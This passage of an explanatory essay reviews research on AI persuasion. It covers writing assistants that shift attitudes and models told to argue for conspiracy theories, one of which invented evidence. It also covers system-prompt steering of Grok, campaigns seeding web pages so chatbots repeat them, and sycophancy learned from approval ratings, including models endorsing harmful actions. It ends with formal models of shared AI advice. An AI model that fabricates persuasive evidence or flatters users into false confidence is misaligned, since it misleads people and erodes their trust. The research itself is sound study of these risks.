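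Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The researchers tried warning people about the bias beforehand or explaining it afterwards, but Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither reduced the shift, which surprised the team.

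Mor Naaman, the senior author, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But if a warning makes no difference, the suggestions' effect can't depend on secrecy, which is another reason to doubt that all manipulation is hidden. A label saying an assistant may be biased could then satisfy a regulator without protecting anyone.

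In a personal network, people could pass the effect on to others. If the nurse regularly drafts messages with an assistant that plays down vaccines, her own opinion of them may become slightly less favorable. Her sister would then get the slanted view from the person she trusts most on the subject, in a message the nurse sincerely believes.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Thomas Costello and others had shown that an AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories by giving them facts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can also talk people into them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after an AI argued for or against it.

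| Model and instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The first two rows show no advantage for the truth. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards rarely stopped it from arguing for the theory, since the standard model did so in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers asked it to. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

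Instructing the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, and the model remained almost as good at arguing against theories. In 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it started presenting facts. In the other conversations, its arguments were weaker. The share of its claims that were plainly false fell from 23% to 6%.

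Belief still rose, because the model could present true facts that looked suspicious and leave out the context. An account of manipulation based on bypassing reason does not cover this one-sided selection. With the two versions of GPT-4o without an accuracy instruction, belief rose by about 11 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, where a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to correct.

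Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually resisted when researchers told it to promote a theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 16%, and average belief fell by 14 points. A provider can therefore build a model that resists this kind of instruction. This protects the public from an app developer who wants to mislead people, but not from the provider, which can train the next version differently.

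Being misled did not make people wary of AI. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for the theory and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. This gap was small, and in the second experiment it could have been due to chance. People also rated the misleading arguments as stronger and less adversarial, probably because the misleading AI agreed with something they already half suspected.

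Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, as premise 3 predicts, but frequent users were harder to persuade. The researchers didn't randomly assign trust or experience, so these are only correlations. Still, a mother who has used an assistant daily for a year may be harder to persuade than a new user who trusts it just as much.

Two other results are more encouraging. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting point, though this correction came immediately, from an AI that addressed each false claim, and ordinary users get nothing like that. People were also reluctant to pass on what they had learned. The share who said they would post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by at most 9 points after they heard the case for it.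 False beliefs from a private chat may therefore spread less among friends than feared.

### Steering by the provider

In all these experiments, researchers steered the assistant. Outside the laboratory, the provider has the most direct control, and xAI's Grok is a well-documented example. When Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025, xAI traced the behavior to a change by an employee who had got around its review process, according to Newsday (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true. Grok replied about attacks on white farmers. Because its answers to different people made nearly the same points, Golbeck concluded that someone had written those points into the system.

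Elon Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, although this doesn't show that he ordered the change. In February, xAI had also blamed an employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. If these explanations are right, one person with access to the system prompt can steer every conversation, even when the provider has good intentions.

Later changes were company policy. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. The answer changed to low fertility rates, a concern Musk often raises (WUSF, 2025). In July, Fortune (2025) described a system prompt that instructed Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could support.

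The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises a test in which the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompt caused most of the slant.

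Steering by prompt was also imprecise. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). After xAI told Grok to be politically incorrect, it praised Hitler, and the company temporarily withdrew the instruction. A provider could probably slant answers more precisely through post-training, which outsiders can't inspect the way they can read a published prompt.

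xAI had published its prompts since May, so anyone who looked them up could see the instructions. On a strict reading of the hidden-influence account, that might clear the company of manipulation. But few people read a chatbot's instructions before asking it a question, and xAI advertised Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". A user who believed this would have taken a deliberate slant for an honest attempt at neutrality. How far Grok's answers changed anyone's beliefs is a separate question, which a test of the answers can't settle.

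### Advertisers and governments

Advertisers can pay the provider to favour a product, or pay the websites that the system reads. The review of AI persuasion warns that providers could sell control over a system's biases to the highest bidder. Reuters found a plan to pay websites and described it in *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, published by The Jerusalem Post. Visigent, an Austin firm, had proposed the plan for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts.

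Visigent would create hundreds of policy pages that chatbots could easily use, buy placements on sites that chatbots already cite, and post on Reddit. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, so the document shows what Visigent offered but not what the campaign bought. Readers may see a label on a sponsored article, but a chatbot could easily omit the label from its summary.

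Governments can threaten to cut off a provider's access to their country. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok after it posted insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother, as reported in Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. The court did not dictate what Grok should say, but a company that wants to keep a national market has a reason to make its system more respectful of that country's leaders. If it changes a model that serves everyone, users abroad will get the more respectful answers too.

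### Steering from outside

Outsiders can change a chatbot's answers without the provider's help, because modern chatbots search the web when someone asks about current events. In USC Annenberg's *From SEO to AIO*, Robert Kozinets and Ulrike Gretzel advise others in public relations to treat AI as an audience in its own right, and compare it to the opinion leaders of the two-step flow.

Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic candidate for Missouri's state legislature, tried to change what a chatbot said about his race in 2026. The chatbot had recommended his primary opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbot then recommended him, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). In a separate test, the research company Caucus AI found that new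 material on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer.

Lloyd's experience is only one before-and-after comparison, and chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days. Caucus AI's business is tracking such answers, so it benefits if the subject seems important. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies democracy and AI at Northeastern University, told the newspaper that the systems change too unpredictably for anyone to control the process well. NOTUS found that most political operatives in Washington showed little interest in the idea, although some thought their early efforts had been fairly successful.

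Voters are better off if a chatbot has accurate information about both candidates, so what Lloyd did was not obviously wrong. The problem arises when the chatbot turns a candidate's description of himself into a recommendation. Voters who read Lloyd's claims on his website know who wrote them and can discount them, but they may take the same claims for an independent judgement when they hear them from an assistant.

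A more harmful case began on 20 October, shortly before the midterms, when a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, as Jessica Brandt describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Brandt thinks the group may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them. Chatbots are especially likely to repeat false claims about breaking news because no reliable source has had time to rebut them.

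Chatbots also draw on openly partisan sources. In a study of more than 3,100 questions, four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers on foreign policy, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Some of those citations may be reasonable, since a government's news agency is good evidence of what it claims.

These cases don't show that chatbots generally leave people worse informed. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people in the UK who used a chatbot to research politics gained as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the web. Planted material can also reach people through search engines, but a search engine shows several competing pages, while an assistant usually gives one answer in its own words.

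### Whether lost customers deter providers

The best reason to expect restraint from providers is that manipulation can drive away users and damage a provider's reputation. Users spotted Grok's fixation on South Africa within a day, and xAI had to explain it publicly. In the farewell experiment, the reply that described grabbing the user's arm raised people's intention to quit from 46 to 74. In the eight-week basic income experiment, users became slightly less willing to keep a covertly biased assistant.

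Whether this is enough depends on what the provider would gain, how likely discovery is and how many users would leave. Suppose a slant would earn the provider $1 per user, and discovery would drive away 5% of users, each worth $100. Discovery would then cost $5 per user, so the slant pays only if the chance of discovery is below one in five. If only 1% would leave, discovery costs $1 per user, and the slant pays unless discovery is certain.

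People are less likely to discover a slant when it is subtle. Most people who used a slanted writing assistant thought its suggestions were balanced, and people whom an AI had misled about a conspiracy theory trusted AI more afterwards. Each user also sees only their own conversations. Researchers can look for patterns across many conversations. *IssueBench* (2025), for example, combines 212 political issues with 3,916 templates for writing requests to make about 2.5 million prompts. But such prompts would probably miss an opinion that an AI companion expresses only to users who have confided in it for months.

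People who recognise manipulation don't always mind it enough to leave. Readers of the farewell exchanges rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, yet they were no more inclined to quit. That promise also kept people in the conversation longest. A company that tested all the replies and tracked cancellations would drop the reply about grabbing the user's arm and keep the promise of one more thing.

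Fear of losing customers can itself motivate manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps lose a large share of their users over time, which gives the companies a reason to make leaving harder. Some customers also want slanted answers. Musk's supporters had complained that Grok was too "woke", so moving its answers to the right may have pleased as many users as it annoyed.

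Other people who can steer a system have little reason to worry about losing its customers. An employee who edits a prompt may not care about next year's subscriptions, and Storm-1516 doesn't depend on subscribers. An owner may value political influence more than revenue. Google and Microsoft have commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from repeating false accusations, but they can act only after someone notices the problem.

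The risk of losing users probably deters a provider least when those users are attached to an AI companion. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, a speculative essay from before ChatGPT, describes a provider that first optimises chatbots to keep millions of people engaged and later retrains them to persuade. By the time the slant appears, users find it hard to leave. The essay expects defences to improve, and gives only about a 5% chance that persuasion tools are a more important problem than AI alignment.

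When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported something like grief. Attached users may therefore be quick to notice a change in their companion's character. They may also be slow to leave, since a competitor can't offer the same companion or its memory of their conversations. A widower who talks to his companion every evening would lose far more by cancelling his subscription than by putting up with its new opinions about a tax.

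## Assistants that agree with their users

A provider can slant an assistant's answers without trying to promote any particular belief. If it trains the assistant to please people, and people like to hear that they are right, the assistant will tend to support whatever each user already thinks. This sycophancy is the accidental route in premise 4.

### How training on approval produces agreement

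No company can write down a formula for a good answer, so in post-training providers use people's ratings as a stand-in. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains that this goes wrong because raters, like everyone else, prefer information that fits their beliefs and reasoning that reaches comforting conclusions. Their ratings therefore reward agreement as well as accuracy, and the training process cannot separate the two.

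Even a slight preference among raters for answers that agree with them can make a model more agreeable. Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally accurate answers and, 55% of the time, choose the one that supports their own view. Accuracy can't explain those choices, so the model learns that agreement earns a slightly better score. More training strengthens this tendency unless another training signal counteracts it, as one apparently did at OpenAI until the April 2025 update weakened it.

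An assistant can flatter users even while contradicting them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you." They call this social sycophancy, meaning that the model affirms users' actions and self-image as well as their claims.

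Someone who manipulates a user usually has a conclusion in mind, whereas a sycophantic assistant takes the conclusion from the user. It may tell a mother who writes that she would rather delay the MMR vaccine that her caution is understandable, and tell another who writes that she has no patience with anti-vaccine nonsense that she is right to be firm. The provider wants neither outcome, and a researcher who averaged the two answers would find no slant. Sycophancy comes closer to manipulation if the provider knows that agreement keeps customers and leaves the behavior in place for that reason. The provider is then exploiting a weakness for profit, although it still has no belief to promote.

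### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and found that on average they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all the posts chosen, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. In one case, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder.

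The models also endorsed harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, in 47% of the replies that took a clear side. A typical model took a clear side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about such actions, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten overall. Some of the other replies answered the user's question without mentioning the harmful action, which a user could easily take as approval. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

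Cheng and colleagues tested how such advice affects people by asking 800 Americans to recall a real conflict of their own, such as a time they had left someone out, and discuss it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was given hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite (instructions from an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Participants then rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

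People who talked to the agreeable version felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. One would expect this, since people know much more about their own quarrels than about other people's. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after agreeable advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

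A warm, chatty style made no detectable difference to these judgements. Whether people thought the advice came from a human or an AI didn't matter either, although they trusted the supposed human more. As in the experiments on conspiracy theories, advice could change people's minds even when they didn't much trust its source. Participants also thought the agreeable chatbot gave better answers and were more willing to use it again, and many described it as "objective" or "fair".

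The main weakness is that nobody got neutral advice. The other chatbot told people they had behaved badly, whatever they had done. The 1.04-point gap could therefore come mostly from flattery raising people's opinion of their own conduct, or mostly from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that when they tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval.

### Three weeks of agreement

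Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral adviser in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had GPT-4o write a reply, then removed any praise or agreement in a second step. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to this neutral AI, a sycophantic one, one that challenged them, or no AI. The three AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose subjects on which the user might be about to do something unwise, so that agreement could do harm.

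People who talked to the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than people whose AI challenged them, but they were not detectably more certain, or less humble about what they knew, than people who talked to the neutral AI. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. These results suggest that much of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot, although their measures were different.

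The sycophantic AI did change how other people compared with it. Participants who used the neutral AI felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. With the sycophantic AI, the difference was only 0.13 points. These participants were also somewhat less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with them. The group without AI did not take the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so the difference could mean that the neutral AI raised satisfaction and the sycophantic AI did not change it.

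A shorter experiment by the same team bears on premise 2. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people thought about the friend, partner or relative they would normally have asked. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), and Ibrahim and colleagues did not check whether anyone skipped the conversation with that person. But a mother who feels she has already discussed the vaccine enough has less reason to phone her sister, who might have disagreed with her.

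### Whether agreement hardens opinions

Political opinions allow a more direct test, because researchers can measure how extreme they are and how certain people are of them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o in four groups, described in Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026). One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, another with a chatbot that questioned it, and a third with a chatbot given no special instructions. The fourth group talked about cats and dogs.

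*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while a questioning one made them 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions had no clear effect on extremity, so the result applies to chatbots instructed to agree. People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

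The third experiment separated validation from evidence by having some chatbots use facts to agree or disagree with users, while others did so without any. Agreement made attitudes more extreme than disagreement did, but only when the chatbot supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant could therefore stop flattering its users and still make their opinions more extreme, if it kept choosing facts that supported those opinions.

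Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why selectively chosen facts mislead. They adapted a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The 557 players saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. A chatbot then gave them two more sequences that fitted the rule, and they guessed again after each. A player who thinks the numbers must go up by two learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, which fits both that idea and the real rule. The sequence 2, 8, 14 would expose the mistake because it fits only the real rule.

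| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. It never gave a false example, but its players still became more confident in rules that were mostly wrong. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise players but was not told which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so flattering language did no visible extra harm. The comparison with the random-number group is a little uncertain because more of its players dropped out. The game was also about numbers, so players had no existing beliefs to defend.

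Other experiments have found that agreement does little. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4 about an issue such as housing or immigration. The researchers told GPT-4 to strengthen the person's view, weaken it, or talk about something else. It lowered people's confidence, and the effect was still there up to 21 days later, but there was no evidence that it could raise confidence. In a conference abstract on this work, *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik put the fall at about four points and say more cautiously that GPT-4 lowered confidence "more reliably" than it raised it.

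One possible reason is that people who already feel sure have little room to become surer. They may also know the arguments for their side, so an agreeable chatbot tells them little that is new. But this doesn't always happen. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that voters in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues became more attached to their candidate after talking to a bot that shared their preference.

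Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller study, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They asked 83 people whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, then had them discuss it with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that opposed them, reinforced their view or gave both sides. Of those who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their stance, compared with 33% for the reinforcing one and 31% for the balanced one. With 27 to 29 people in each group, only the difference between opposing and balanced was statistically significant. A third of people changed their stance even after the chatbot reinforced their view, which suggests that many of these opinions were not very settled.

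Participants then discussed the same question with a person who followed a script and disagreed with them. Those who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had used the opposing one. At least for a polite conversation on a subject that few people take personally, this is evidence against the worry, raised by Cheng and colleagues' results, that flattery makes people stubborn with one another.

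### Delusions

The most serious fears about sycophancy concern people who are losing touch with reality. Dohnány and colleagues, two of whom see patients in British mental health services, propose that a user and a chatbot can draw each other further into a false belief. They compare this to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for when two people share and reinforce a delusion.

If a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues are whispering about him and the chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable, he may take this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and state the suspicion more firmly. The model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so his firmer statement makes firmer agreement more likely. A friend would probably object at some point, but the man may be seeing less of his friends. People with psychosis are at particular risk because they tend to reach confident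 conclusions from very little evidence. Other people may be at risk too, since United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral this way.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoid. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the feedback loop can occur between two copies of a language model instructed to play these parts, but not whether a person would respond like the simulated worker.

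The evidence about real people comes from case reports. Journalists have described suicides, attempted killings and delusions that seemed to develop through conversations with chatbots, and the two clinicians have met similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. These reports can establish that a delusion grew while someone was talking to a chatbot, but seldom that it would not have grown without the chatbot, because early psychosis may itself be the reason a person talks to a chatbot all night.

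Researchers also can't estimate how common this is from case reports. The paper cites estimates of 2% to 24%, but these count people who use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, nearly all of whom presumably have no delusions. It puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million. If 20 in every 100,000 of them would develop psychosis in a given year even if they never used it, that would be 140,000 people, many of whom would probably tell ChatGPT what they believed. Hundreds of alarming stories could then appear whether the chatbot caused no psychosis or thousands of cases. To find out which, researchers would have to follow a large group of users and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

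### A friend who always agrees

Cheng and colleagues suspect that flattering advice may leave people worse off than no advice, but they could not test this because everyone in their experiments got some kind of advice. In principle, a friend who always agrees with you is no worse than no friend at all, if you know that she always agrees. She would agree whether you were right or wrong, so her agreement is not evidence that you are right, and you can ignore it.

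The harm comes from mistaking a flattering assistant for an honest adviser. Suppose a woman is 50% sure that she was right in a quarrel. She thinks her assistant would agree with her 90% of the time if she were right and 30% of the time if she were wrong. Given those estimates, its agreement should triple her odds of being right, raising her confidence from 50% to 75%. But if the assistant always agrees, its agreement is no evidence that she was right, and the 25-point increase is unjustified. Most people learn over the years which of their friends are flatterers, but the participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased.

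Still, an assistant usually does more than agree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave AI advice to 1,500 people across 30 kinds of moral and practical decisions. The AI was measurably sycophantic, flattering people and offering more considerations in favour of whatever they were inclined to do. Yet on average its advice moved them away from their first inclination, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted. The effect weakened when the researchers made the AI more sycophantic. The advice probably moved people because even a lopsided answer often contains a point they had not considered.

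This finding is the best evidence that a somewhat sycophantic assistant can be better than none, though moving away from a first inclination isn't an improvement if the inclination was right. Participants also did not prefer more sycophantic advice, whereas 54.6% of the 500 people who tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots chose the sycophantic one. Those people had brought personal problems and mostly said the chatbot understood them best, so they may have wanted something other than good advice.

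The value of an agreeable assistant therefore probably depends on how much it knows that the user doesn't. It knows a great deal about vaccines and mortgages, so users will learn something from it even if it flatters them. But when a user describes a quarrel with their sister, the assistant has only one side's account, and most of what it can add is a judgment about who is right. That judgment is worthless if it always favors the user. The assistant can also do harm if the user turns to it instead of calling someone who knows them both.

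### The same assistant, different answers

Sycophancy complicates premise 5, that a few systems spread the same slant to everyone, because the same tendency to agree produces different answers for different people. *AI Pandering (2026)* reports a test in which simulated users with various political outlooks talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations, recommended different news sources to different political camps, and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's politics more when they could accurately infer those politics from the conversation. Neither study measured effects on human users' beliefs.

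Batista and Griffiths's mathematics gives some idea of what might happen. Let *h* be a hypothesis, d₀ the evidence a person already has, and d₁ a new piece of evidence from a chatbot that selects it as though the person's own suggestion were true. If people take d₁ for ordinary evidence and update correctly, then averaged over everyone,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

In words, the average belief stays exactly where it was, even though each person's belief moves.

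Suppose 100 mothers each think there is a 40% chance that a vaccine is dangerous. When they talk to an assistant, 40 of them suggest that it is dangerous and 60 that it is safe. The assistant tells each mother either a worrying story or a reassuring one. Worrying stories would make up 80% of all stories if the vaccine were dangerous and 20% if it were safe, and the assistant picks as if each mother's suggestion were true. On average, 32 of the first group and 12 of the second hear a worrying story. Those 44 mothers now put the chance of danger at 73%, and the other 56 put it at 14%. The average estimate is still 40%, but mothers who began with the same belief now disagree sharply. If the vaccine is safe and the assistant instead picks stories at their true frequency, only 20 mothers hear a worrying one, and the average estimate falls to 26%.

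Real assistants are less accommodating than this one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved away from their first inclinations on average. Much also depends on how people ask. A mother who writes "Is the MMR vaccine safe?" will probably get much the same answer as everyone else, because she hasn't expressed an opinion that the assistant could agree with. She does express one if she writes that she has a bad feeling about the vaccine. The same assistant may therefore bring people closer together on questions where they have no view yet, and drive them further apart where they already have one.

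## Whether shared AI advice makes beliefs more alike

Premise 5 is that many people use the same few AI systems and so are exposed to any slant or error those systems have. Sycophancy works against this, but an assistant may still give much the same answer to users who express no opinion. Hearing the same answer may not lead people to the same beliefs, and studies of "homogenization" often measure something other than whether beliefs become more alike.

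Similar AI outputs, similar human writing, similar beliefs and shared errors are different things. Suppose two mothers in different towns ask an assistant about the MMR vaccine. If they get almost identical replies, the AI outputs are similar. If both paste a paragraph of the reply into an email to their child's nursery, their writing is similar too, even if one of them doesn't believe what she pasted. If they used to disagree about the vaccine and now agree, their beliefs have become more alike. If the assistant gave both of them the wrong age for the second dose, they may share an error.

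It is not in itself harmful for people to agree on something true, such as that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) makes a similar point about AI outputs, which may become more alike partly because training makes them more accurate and less toxic. The worry is that people will share the same errors, or settle on one answer to questions such as how to reduce poverty, where a society benefits from having several answers to try.

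### How copying can weaken a majority

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a large group can be much more reliable than its members if they judge independently. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, about 61 of them will be right on average. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 people err, which happens about 2% of the time.

Now 20 of them copy a single adviser who is right 80% of the time. When the adviser is right, the majority almost always is too. When the adviser is wrong, the other 81 people have to produce 51 correct answers by themselves, which they manage about a third of the time. The majority's chance of being right is therefore

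0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.87

| People who copy an adviser | Average person's chance of being right | Majority is right, if they all copy the same adviser | Majority is right, if each copies a different, independent adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% | over 99% |
| 40 | 68% | 80% | over 99% |

Copying makes each copier more accurate, and it makes the group less accurate only if they copy the same source. Competition between providers could therefore help a lot. If the 40 copiers split evenly between two advisers that make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right about 94% of the time, compared with 80% when they all copy one adviser.

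The example makes crowds look more reliable than they are, because real people share misconceptions. If each person had only a 45% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 16% of the time, and 20 people copying the same adviser would raise that to about 73%. Even in the original crowd, where each person has a 60% chance of being right, 20 people copying an adviser would not make the majority less reliable if the adviser were right at least about 97% of the time. Assistants may well be that accurate about well-known vaccine myths, but probably not about the details of a local election.

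### One adviser that never changes its view

Most people combine an adviser's view with those of friends and relatives rather than copying it outright. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this in 1974. Each person starts with a number, such as their estimate of the share of the town's budget that goes to schools. In every round, they replace it with a weighted average of their own number and other people's.

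We can add an assistant that always gives the same figure, and let everyone give it a weight *w*. The rest of each person's weight goes to people in the town, including themselves. After each round,

a person's new gap to the assistant = (1 − *w*) × the average old gap among the people they listen to

If *w* is 0.05, the gap shrinks by 5% each round and halves in about 14 rounds, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. A town where everyone starts 20 points above the assistant's figure is about 10 points above it after 14 rounds and 2 after 45. A round has no fixed length in the model and could be a day or a year.

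The people in one town would come to agree even without the assistant, since repeated averaging removes the differences between people who are all connected. The assistant changes the figure they agree on. It also makes beliefs more alike across towns that never talk to each other. Without it, one town might settle on 40% and another on 25%, but if both consult the same assistant, both end up at its figure.

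This outcome depends on people gradually forgetting what they knew at the start. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later studied a version in which people hold on to their first estimate. Suppose everyone permanently gives it a weight *e*, because it rests on evidence of their own, and otherwise listens equally to everyone in town. The town's average then settles at

(*e* × average first estimate + *w* × assistant's figure) ÷ (*e* + *w*)

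If *e* is 0.2 and *w* is 0.05, the average moves one-fifth of the way to the assistant's figure and stops. Two people whose first estimates were 10 points apart end up 2 points apart. The gap would be the same if they had given the assistant's 5% to their neighbours instead, so the assistant shifts opinion without making people more alike. The greater danger in this model is that people stop relying on what they have seen for themselves. If they come to think that their own evidence hardly matters, and *e* falls to 0.1, the average moves a third of the way and the two people end up only 1 point apart.

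The result changes again if the assistant tells each user something different. If people give no weight to their first estimates, two users who hear figures 40 points apart end up 2 points apart when *w* is 0.05, because their neighbours' views mostly cancel out the difference, and 36 points apart when *w* is 0.9. Personalised answers therefore preserve disagreement mainly among people who listen to the assistant much more than to one another. An assistant that repeated each user's first opinion would have the same effect as extra weight on that opinion.

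In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed that this kind of averaging leads a large society to the truth if first estimates are right on average, people err independently so that their errors cancel out, and the influence of even the most influential source shrinks towards zero as the society grows. An assistant that never changes its view violates the last condition. In the first version of the model, everyone eventually adopts its figure, however small *w* is. In the second version, its influence is *w* ÷ (*e* + *w*), or 20% in the example, whether the society has a thousand members or 100 million. If the assistant is 10 points out, a large society will be 2 points out. The assistant does less harm to a family of four, because four people's errors don't cancel very well anyway, and a good assistant would probably improve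 the family's estimate.

### An adviser that learns from its users

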